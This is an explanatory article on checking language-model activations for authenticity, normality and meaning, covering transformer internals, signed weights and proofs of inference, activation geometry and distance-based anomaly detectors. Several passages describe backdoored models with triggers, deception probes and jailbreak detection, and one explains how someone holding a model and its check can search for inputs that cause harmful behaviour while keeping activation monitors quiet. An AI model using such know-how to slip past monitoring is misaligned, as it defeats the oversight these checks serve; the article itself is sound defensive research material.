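# Checking the Internal Representations of Neural Networks for Validity and Tampering

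## What does it mean to check a network's internal representations?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, that later steps use. Researchers call such a list an internal representation when they treat it as carrying information about the input or the task.

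There are practical reasons to check these numbers as well as the output. A customer who sends a question to a model on someone else's server gets an answer but no evidence of which model produced it. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that an engineer who can confirm that an answer is right still cannot tell whether the network reached it by a normal internal process or an abnormal one. And if a researcher claims that a certain activation represents "this statement is false", other people should be able to test that claim.

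### One sentence through a small transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that handles text as a sequence of positions. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to follow by hand. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) runs it on the unfinished sentence "Data visualization empowers". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are usually words, pieces of words or single characters. This text becomes four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". For each token, the model looks up a stored list of numbers, called the token embedding, and adds a second list to it that encodes the token's position. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each list has 768 numbers (*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, 2024).

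The stored embeddings belong to the model's weights: numbers that training fixes and that stay the same for every input afterwards. Activations change with the input, because the network computes them afresh each time. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give the standard formula for one unit ("neuron") of a network:

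$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in G_j} w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the number that neuron $j$ produces, $G_j$ is the set of neurons that feed into it, $w_{ij}$ are the weights on those connections, and $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With incoming values 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6, so the neuron produces 0.4. "Activation" can mean this single number, but in work on language models it usually means the whole list of numbers that a layer computes at one token position.

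Twelve layers, also called blocks, follow the embedding. They have the same structure but different weights. Each begins with attention, the only step that moves information between positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value from the list at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value it adds. So the position of "powers" can draw on "Data", but not the other way round. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concludes that only the last position has access to the whole input, which makes it a natural place to take a reading. The block then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

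Neither step overwrites the list it started from. Both add their result to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

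$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from attention and from the feed-forward network. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

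Our four tokens therefore produce 4 × 12 × 768 = 36,864 numbers in the residual stream alone, counting one reading per layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, like the one in *Language-Switching Triggers*, produces 131,072 for a single token. We can picture each list as a point in activation space, which has one axis per number. The individual axes have little meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole stream and the matrices that interact with it wouldn't change the model's behaviour. This is why most checks work with distances and directions between whole lists rather than with individual entries.

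### Three questions about one activation

One might first check whether an activation is authentic, meaning that the claimed model computed it from the claimed input. Anyone who has the true weights can do this by repeating the arithmetic. If a server reports that the neuron above received 2 and 3 and output 0.9, the checker can recompute the output, get 0.4 and reject the report. Anchuri and colleagues build a verification protocol out of local checks like this one, which don't require the checker to judge whether the model is any good.

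A separate check is whether an activation is normal, meaning that it resembles those the model produces when it works as it should. This check requires a standard of comparison. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally, and define "normal" as consistent with that set.

The remaining question is whether an activation carries the content that someone has labelled it with, such as "the text is in French" or "the model has recognised a test".

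An activation can be authentic, normal and correctly labelled, and any one of these properties can fail while the others hold, although people often use a word like "valid" for all three. If a provider swaps the advertised model for a cheaper one, the activations may be normal for the cheaper model but are not authentic. If the provider faithfully runs a model with a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), the activations are authentic but may be far from normal on a triggered input. An activation can also be authentic and normal but wrongly labelled, for example when the label says it tracks the language of a text but it actually tracks the text's length.

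### Where a fault can enter

The input is the easiest place to reach, since anyone who can use a model can choose what to send it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that outputs "airplane" for pictures of airplanes and, through a different internal process, for pictures containing a small checkerboard pattern that serves as a trigger.

A fault can enter through the weights if someone has edited or replaced the developer's released file on the server. It can also enter at the activations, when an operator adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs (a technique called steering) or when a server reports numbers that no model computed.

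Finally, the model may have learned a faulty computation during training, with nobody tampering afterwards. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them gives right answers on most photographs. This shortcut is hard to catch with any test that looks for abnormal processing, because if the trusted photographs also show cows on grass, the shortcut is the model's normal process. The mistake is to interpret the activation as "cow" when it depends on the grass.

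| Where the fault enters | Example | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A trigger, or an image altered to mislead | Normality |
| Weights | A cheaper or edited model behind the advertised name | Authenticity; normality too, if the edit acts only on some inputs |
| Activation | A vector added during the run, or invented numbers | Authenticity; meaning too, if a reader takes the added content for the model's own |
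| Learned computation | A shortcut that usually gives the right answer | Meaning; normality only if the trusted set is free of the shortcut |

A backdoor belongs in two rows because poisoned training data or an edit to the weights adds the behaviour to the network, and an input then triggers it.

### What a hash or a proof certifies

Cryptography has strong tools for checking authenticity. A hash function condenses a file into a short string called a digest, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. According to *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, any change to a message will very probably change its digest, and finding two messages with the same digest is computationally infeasible. If a developer publishes the digest of a weight file with a digital signature, anyone can confirm that their copy matches the original bit for bit.

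The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, recommends signing models, but its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) states that a signature does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors, recommended signatures for models and, as a separate task, research into detecting backdoors. It also reported a public model whose published hashes no longer matched its file. The owner had probably updated the model and forgotten to update the hashes, so even a failed check did not settle whether anything was wrong.

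Developers sign their full-precision weights, but people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantized copy, in which somebody else has rounded the weights to a few bits each, so the developer's signature doesn't cover the file they run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of such copies and found none that recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the file exactly. After supplying two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files from four of these repositories. They note that an exact rebuild offers no protection if the source weights were already malicious. Hashing activations instead of files has another problem, because harmless rounding differences between machines are enough to change the hash.

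A cryptographic proof goes further than a hash because it covers a computation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to keep its model secret. The company first publishes a commitment, a string that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the company from later passing off another model as the committed one. It then gives each customer an answer and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produces this answer from the customer's input. The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of that statement. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the proof must show for every matrix multiplication that the input equals the output of the previous stage, the product is correct and the weights match the commitment.

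Anchuri and colleagues put the overhead of generating such proofs at a factor of 1,000 or more, and cite a system that needs around 15 minutes to prove one inference by a language model of up to 13 billion parameters. This overhead is a major argument for tests on activations that require less computation.

A proof of inference shows only that the committed model computed a given answer. If a developer trains a model with a backdoor, commits to it and serves it faithfully, every proof will verify, including those for inputs that contain the trigger. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that proofs of inference assume the model was trained correctly. Other proofs certify a property of the model itself. The system in *Certified but Private* (2026), for example, covers properties such as robustness without revealing the weights. These guarantees extend only to the stated property under the stated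 conditions, and Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a certified accuracy audit at over 99% yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Nobody has managed to define what makes a model sound or honest in general in a form that a proof system can use.

### Three kinds of check

Tests that work on the activations themselves come in three kinds, and they differ in what the checker must already have.

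A checker can test whether internal representations are authentic by comparing them with a reference run. The checker repeats the computation on a model and machine they trust, then measures how much the two sets of numbers differ. This requires more than the other methods, because the checker needs the true weights and the hardware to run them.

Comparing activations with a trusted set requires a collection of inputs on which the model works normally. The checker computes an anomaly score, which measures how far a new activation departs from those the trusted inputs produce. Because the score depends on the trusted set, an unusual but harmless input can score high, and a fault already present in the set is treated as normal.

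Reading by a trained classifier needs labelled examples. The checker collects activations from, say, French and English texts and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart while the model's weights stay fixed. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes the linear version as a common way to analyse whether the stream encodes certain information. A linear probe computes

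$$s = v \cdot h + b$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight from the list $v$, adds the results and a constant $b$ to get a score $s$, and outputs "French" if $s$ is above zero.

These checks share a weakness with the models they are applied to, which comes from the way networks learn. A function is differentiable if it has a well-defined slope at each point, so that a tiny change in any input number produces a predictable, proportionate change in the output. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each input number. Networks are differentiable almost everywhere, and training depends on this because it uses the gradient to determine which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Probes and most distance formulas are differentiable too. When one differentiable function feeds into another, the slopes multiply. If an activation rises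 by 3 for each unit increase in some input number, and the check's score falls by 2 for each unit increase in the activation, then the score falls by 6 for each unit increase in the input.

Anyone who holds both the model and the check can therefore compute which small changes to an input or to the weights would lower the check's score, and can constrain the search to keep the model's output the same. The search is harder with text, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Lyons Keenan and colleagues consider every method that looks for anomalies in activation space vulnerable to this, because an attacker can craft inputs that cause harmful behaviour while producing activations that resemble normal ones.

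### Measuring errors

A check usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The check can then make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of faulty cases it passes.

A check might give three sound activations anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three faulty ones scores of 3, 5 and 6. If it flags everything above 2.5, it catches all the faults but also flags the sound activation that scored 4, so the false-alarm rate is one third and the miss rate is zero. Raising the threshold to 4.5 eliminates the false alarm but misses the faulty activation that scored 3, so the miss rate rises to one third. No threshold avoids both errors, because one of the sound activations scores higher than one of the faulty ones.

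To compare checks without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of faults caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. In the example, there are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of one faulty and one sound case. The faulty case with a score of 3 scores higher than the sound cases at 1 and 2 but lower than the one at 4, while the faulty cases at 5 and 6 score higher than all three sound cases. That puts 8 of the 9 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of about 0.89. A check that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates faulty from sound cases perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0.

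The AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, so two checks with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the low false-alarm rates that a busy service needs. It also does not depend on how common faults are. When faults are rare, even a check with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

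## What do normal activations look like geometrically?

Testing whether an activation is abnormal requires knowing where normal activations lie. They are concentrated in small parts of activation space. If they filled the space evenly, no point would look more suspicious than any other. Researchers have measured several regularities in how normal activations are distributed, but most hold only for some models, layers and concepts.

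### Concepts as directions

A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of coordinates, so moving along it usually changes many of an activation's numbers at once. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts such as "the text is in French" as directions. A linear probe relies on this because it can only measure how far an activation lies along a direction.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tested whether concepts correspond to directions in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used the model's final matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They took pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. If the model has a male-to-female direction, the difference between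 "man" and "woman" should point the same way. For each pair, they estimated the direction from all the other pairs and measured how closely that pair's difference aligned with it. For 26 of 27 concepts, including verb forms, capital cities and translations, the pairs aligned much better than random pairs of words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

They also changed the model's output this way. After "Long live the", LLaMA-2 assigns the highest probability to "king". When they added a vector derived from the male-to-female direction to the last activation, "queen" became the most likely next word, and when they added the largest amount of the vector, "king" dropped out of the top five.

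These experiments concern the output end of the network, but a check may well read activations from the middle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the theory covers only the last layer, although experiments tend to find the clearest directions in intermediate ones. Nobody has explained the mismatch. They conclude that the hypothesis has no general answer and that researchers have to test it separately for each combination of model, layer, concept and dataset. One of their examples is a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games, which had a direction for a slightly different concept from the one people first looked for. Linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's.

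Claims about the angles between concepts are weaker. Park, Choe and Veitch reported that concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, lie nearly at right angles under a suitable measure of angle. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more than 900 related concepts in newer models and found that categories form regular geometric figures. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same right angles and figures appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Arithmetic supports this objection, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 axes are already nearly perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Finding that two concepts are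 perpendicular is therefore almost uninformative.

### More features than axes

A space with 768 axes has room for only 768 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, and a language model probably has to represent many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

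Features stored this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along the next direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, even though the second feature is absent. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active, its reading rises to 0.62. The toy network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together and a non-linear step filters out small false readings. Higher-dimensional spaces also have much more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

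Elhage, Hume and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and later work hasn't removed the doubt. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses a toy model with 100 features in 20 units. The researchers supplied the features, so they can compute the amount of superposition exactly. This is impossible in a real model because nobody has the true list of features. If large models do use superposition, a moderate reading along a concept's direction could come from the concept itself or from several unrelated features that overlap with it.

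### Circles and clusters

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do the months. They searched using sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, by looking for groups of entries that point in similar directions.

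A circle in a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that the model has a two-dimensional feature, because two one-dimensional features can also be plotted in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, since a model could store them as two independent numbers. The position of a day of the week on a circle passes because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

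Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, so that late on Monday would lie a little towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea and mostly rejected it. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved the activation along this curve at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The later layers hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. Naming a clock time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, about as much as an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle changed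 it by between one and two hours.

Gupta and colleagues then looked at nearly 50,000 web excerpts that end in the name of a day. The activations for any one day initially seemed widely scattered, by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. They replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. This removed the shift that the preceding text had caused in all seven days together. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this result may not extend to colour or other concepts that really are continuous. It also remains uncertain whether a weak reaction to small pushes reliably marks where natural activations lie.

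Points between normal activations may therefore not be normal, which a check has to account for. The centre of the circle is the average of all seven days, so a test that measured distance from the average in this plane would rate the centre as the most normal point, even though no day's cluster lies there. Context also shifts the clusters, so cluster positions estimated from a trusted set of one kind of text would be wrong for another.

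### Few dimensions and very unequal spread

A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is two. One way to estimate the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of activations is to count the neighbours within a small radius of a point, then double the radius and count again. The count roughly doubles on a curve, quadruples on a sheet, and grows by a factor of 2^d in *d* dimensions.

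Principal component analysis gives a simpler picture, though it only detects flat structure. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) applied it to four Gemma 3 models, whose activations have between 1,152 and 5,376 numbers. The models answered factual questions, half of them under an instruction to lie, and classifiers tried to tell the two conditions apart using only a few components. Five components gave an AUROC above 0.90 in all four models, and fifty gave at least 0.994. So about 1–4% of the available dimensions held nearly everything needed to separate the two conditions. The prompts were narrow, however, and a model's activations on all kinds of text will occupy more dimensions.

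The single largest component did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80. Kumar takes this as decisive evidence against a single deception direction. But a linear probe on the full activation also uses a single direction, and Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998 on the same data. A more cautious reading is that the direction with the most variation isn't the one that separates lies from honest answers. A check that keeps only the largest components may therefore discard the information needed to tell them apart.

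The spread along individual axes is even more uneven. A few coordinates at a few token positions take values 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than is typical for the layer, according to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). These massive activations can stay almost constant whatever the input, and they act as a fixed offset that draws attention towards particular tokens. Suppose an activation has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one of size 1,000. The large entry contributes 99.6% of the squared length. Two such activations that share this entry and have nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.996, so they would look almost identical in a naive comparison.

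*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward, and reports the same pattern across model sizes and families. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrow the cause down to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward network. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model, and massive activations appear when its value exceeds a threshold. Their purpose is less settled. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, observe that massive activations grow during training in step with the model's resistance to small disturbances of its token embeddings. Massive activations are part of a model's normal operation, so it would be anomalous for one to be missing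 at a position where the model usually produces it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the whole residual stream vector also gets longer as it passes through the layers. This is expected, since every layer adds to the stream. For example, adding twelve perpendicular vectors of length 1 to a starting vector of length 1 gives a length of √13, or about 3.6. A length limit that suits an early layer would therefore raise constant false alarms at a late one.

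### The same behaviour from different numbers

Everything so far describes the activations of particular trained models. Another set of weights can compute exactly the same outputs with activations that look quite different.

If a network's hidden vector is (3, 4) and its readout multiplies the coordinates by 1 and 2 and adds the results, the output is 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. If the earlier weights are changed to double the first coordinate and halve the second, the vector becomes (6, 2). Changing the readout's multipliers to 0.5 and 4 keeps the output at 6 × 0.5 + 2 × 4 = 11, and the two versions of the network give the same output for every other input too.

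The geometry has changed, though. The vector's length has grown from 5 to about 6.3. The vector (4, −3), which was perpendicular to (3, 4), becomes (8, −1.5), which is only 29° from (6, 2). The new vector (6, 2) is 3.6 units from the old one, so a check fitted to normal activations around (3, 4) might raise an alarm even though the behaviour is identical.

Park and colleagues give the general form of this example for the last step of a language model. Any invertible linear change to the final activation, with a compensating change to the token vectors, leaves every next-token probability the same. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't favor one version over another. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which derives linear concepts from a simplified model of language, therefore calls it surprising that ordinary distances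 and angles sometimes reflect meaning.

Elsewhere in the network, the permitted changes depend on what the next step does with the numbers. Inside a feed-forward layer, one can reorder the neurons freely as long as their outgoing weights move with them, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. One can also rescale a neuron if its non-linear function only replaces negative numbers with zero, because doubling the incoming weights then doubles the output, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the effect. Many language models use smoother functions, where doubling the input doesn't exactly double the output, so rescaling a neuron this way changes the layer's result.

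Attention allows more changes because it only uses the match between a query and a key. This match is the same multiply-and-add as in the example, so we can read (3, 4) as a key and (1, 2) as a query. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, any invertible linear change to the keys preserves the model's function if the queries get the matching change. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which rules out some of these changes, but the remaining ones can still alter lengths and angles. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical behaviour.

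The residual stream allows fewer such changes, because most transformers normalise it before each block uses it, typically by dividing by the root mean square of its entries. Stretching one axis, as in the example, would change this divisor. Rotation preserves it, so we can still rotate the stream and its matrices together without changing the model's output, provided we first move any learned scale factors for individual coordinates into the following matrix. If the model also subtracts the average of the entries, as GPT-2 does, we must fold that step into the weights too. We can also multiply everything written to the stream by the same positive number, since the normalisation cancels it, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

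| Change | Where networks allow it | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Neurons in a feed-forward layer | Lengths, angles, distances | Which coordinate does what |
| Rescaling single coordinates | Neurons that cut negative values to zero | Which concepts a linear probe can read | Lengths, angles, distances |
| Any invertible linear change | Queries and keys in standard attention | Which concepts a linear probe can read | Lengths, angles, distances |
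| Rotation | Residual stream, under the two conditions above | Lengths, angles, distances | Every individual coordinate |
| Uniform rescaling | Residual stream with normalisation | Angles, ratios of distances | Lengths, distances |

Even massive activations, which seem characteristic of real transformers, depend on the choice of axes. A suitable rotation can spread a single value of 1,000 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, leaving each with a magnitude of about 15.6. The rotated model would produce the same outputs without any massive activations.

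A checker deals with one particular set of weights, and the geometry of that set is a fact whatever other versions are possible. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that researchers must show the geometry to be stable across training runs before they claim it more widely. Some properties do hold across models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. This fits the table, where linear readability survives changes that destroy angles.

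Some evidence also suggests that different models share a pattern. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) used persistent homology, which connects points within a growing radius and records when clusters merge and loops form. In six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, hidden malicious instructions in the input made clusters merge at larger distances and reduced the number of loops. For Mistral 7B, summaries of these merges and loops separated normal from attacked inputs perfectly on held-out data. But each summary described 4,096 activations, so it can't classify a single activation, and the researchers still needed normal activations from the same model for comparison.

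No pattern in a single list of numbers therefore makes it a valid activation in every model. To check whether an activation is normal, one has to collect trusted activations from the same weights, at the same layer and the same kind of token position, and fit the check to those. A distance score depends on all of these choices. How well a fitted check works on another model is a practical question.

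## How do distance and density tests flag an abnormal activation?

A distance test measures how far a new activation lies from trusted ones. A density test estimates how common trusted activations are near the new one. Neither test needs examples of faults, so both can be used to look for attacks that nobody has seen before.

### A permitted range for each neuron

The simplest check compares each activation with its normal range of values. Engineers have used such limits against hardware faults, such as a high-energy particle flipping a bit in a processor. If the flipped bit is a high-order one, a small number becomes enormous. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) describes a self-driving car network in which one flipped bit changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°. The paper's method, Ranger, runs the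 network on training data and records the largest value in each protected layer. During use, it reduces any larger value to that limit. In the steering example, this brought the angle back to 156.91°. In image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of injected faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44%.

Ranger repairs out-of-range values instead of raising an alarm, but its limits would rarely cause false alarms if used that way. In the image classifier VGG16, fault-free values exceeded them in only 5 of 50,000 cases. The limits work well against random faults because most operations in a network preserve order, so a fault has to be large where it occurs to be large at the output. Small faults stay within the limits, but they usually have little effect on the output. An attacker can make many small changes in a chosen direction, which can add up to a large effect without pushing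 any single value out of range.

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, turn the idea into an anomaly score. For each neuron $j$, they record an interval $I_j$ that runs, for example, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of its values on clean data. The score of an input $x$ is the number of neurons whose value $a_j(x)$ falls outside:

$$s(x) = \#\{\,j : a_j(x) \notin I_j\,\}$$

These intervals are built to leave out 2% of clean values, so on an ordinary input about 40 of 2,000 neurons will have values outside their intervals. One threshold Hinkamp and colleagues use is 10% of the neurons, or 200.

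On twelve tabular datasets, the method reached an average AUROC of at least 0.79 with each of three network sizes. The best of eighteen other detectors, an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input), reached 0.76. The advantage was larger on images. With a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, range counts separated those photographs from pictures of space with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.19 for the autoencoder. But on pictures of optical illusions, an older method that isolates points by random splits scored slightly higher than range counts, 0.9985 to 0.9945.

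On the tabular data, the range counts beat almost all the other detectors even when the networks had random, untrained weights. Hinkamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the check will work even when the network's task has little to do with the anomalies. It also means that much of the score reflects strange inputs, so a high count is weak evidence that the network processed an input strangely. They haven't tried the method on language models, where it would probably suit neurons inside feed-forward layers better than the residual stream, because a harmless rotation of the residual stream changes every coordinate.

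### Distance in units of normal spread

Checking each neuron against its own range misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose two neurons both vary between −2 and 2 but almost always rise and fall together. An activation of (1, −1) is within both ranges, even though the trusted set may contain nothing like it.

The Mahalanobis distance solves this by measuring deviations in units of normal spread. Suppose trusted activations have mean (0, 0) and uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, so the standard deviations are 10 and 1. We divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and then measure ordinary distance from the mean. The point (10, 0) becomes (1, 0), at distance 1, while (0, 5) is unchanged, at distance 5. The second point is more abnormal, even though the first is twice as far from the mean in ordinary distance, because trusted activations often deviate by 10 in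 the first coordinate but very rarely by 5 in the second.

If the coordinates are correlated, we first rotate the axes to the directions in which the trusted activations vary independently, and then rescale. A single formula does both:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the trusted mean and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. If the two neurons above each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the formula reduces to $d^2 = (x^2 - 1.8xy + y^2)/0.19$. The point (1, 1) is then at distance 1.03 and (1, −1) is at distance 4.47. The method assumes trusted activations form a single cloud shaped like a stretched ball. If the cloud is Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), points at equal distance also have equal density, so the distance and density tests are the same test.

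*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made this a standard method for neural networks. The paper studied image classifiers, whose late activations form one cluster per class. A single overall mean could fall in the empty space between clusters, like the centre of the weekday circle, so the method computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then scores each image by its distance to the nearest class mean.

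One experiment used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested whether the score could pick out photographs of house numbers. The network's own confidence in its answer gave an AUROC of 0.899. The Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer gave 0.939, and two additions raised it to 0.991. One addition changed each image slightly in the direction that improved its score, which widened the gap between the scores of normal and abnormal images. The other combined the scores of several layers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of the house numbers, and the version with both additions detected 96.4%.

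A small classifier trained on validation examples determined how much weight each layer received, so this best result uses more than a trusted set. But Lee, Lee and colleagues report that performance held up when they tuned the method using only the training images.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

A set of $n$ trusted examples can vary in at most $n-1$ directions, just as three points in a room always lie in a plane. With 200 examples of an activation that has 896 numbers, at least 697 directions therefore show no variation. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which here would mean dividing by zero, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. With slightly more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists but is unreliable, because the smallest variances come out much too small and harmless new activations then seem extremely far away.

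One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. A common version adds a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, a direction with no observed variation gets a standard deviation of 0.1, so a deviation of 0.3 counts as 3 standard deviations instead of infinitely many.

The result can depend heavily on which constant the checker chooses. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used distance scores to tell jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) from ordinary prompts. On held-out data, the AUROC was 0.660 with a constant of 0.0001, 0.567 with 0.1, and 0.480, slightly worse than chance, with 1. The comparison used only 18 prompts of each kind, so the exact values mean little. But the checker could not have determined from the trusted set which constant to use.

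The alternative is to project each activation down to a few numbers before fitting anything. A checker might keep only the directions with the most variation, but this risks discarding the direction that matters, a risk also seen with Kumar's lying models.

### Neighbours and mixtures

A nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the new activation to the closest trusted ones, say the nearest ten. It doesn't need a covariance matrix, and the trusted activations can form any shape, as long as the set covers the whole shape and a given distance indicates the same degree of abnormality everywhere.

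The spacing between trusted activations often varies from cluster to cluster, so a single distance threshold can miss an abnormal activation. Suppose one cluster has a typical spacing of 0.1 and another has a spacing of 2. A new point 1 unit from the tight cluster is closer to its neighbours than ordinary members of the loose cluster are to theirs, so it passes. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. A rough version divides the point's distance from its neighbours by their typical spacing, which gives 1/0.1 = 10 for the new point and 2/2 = 1 for a member of the loose cluster. This method assumes that the trusted set has enough points in each region to estimate the local spacing.

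Saghir averaged the final-layer activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, over all tokens of a text and tested a ten-neighbour score on the result. The score worked well when the abnormal texts had a different subject, with an AUROC of 0.904 for world news as the trusted set and sports news as the anomaly. The AUROC was only 0.302 when non-toxic conversations were the trusted set and toxic ones the anomaly, so in most pairs the toxic conversation was closer to the trusted examples than the non-toxic one was.

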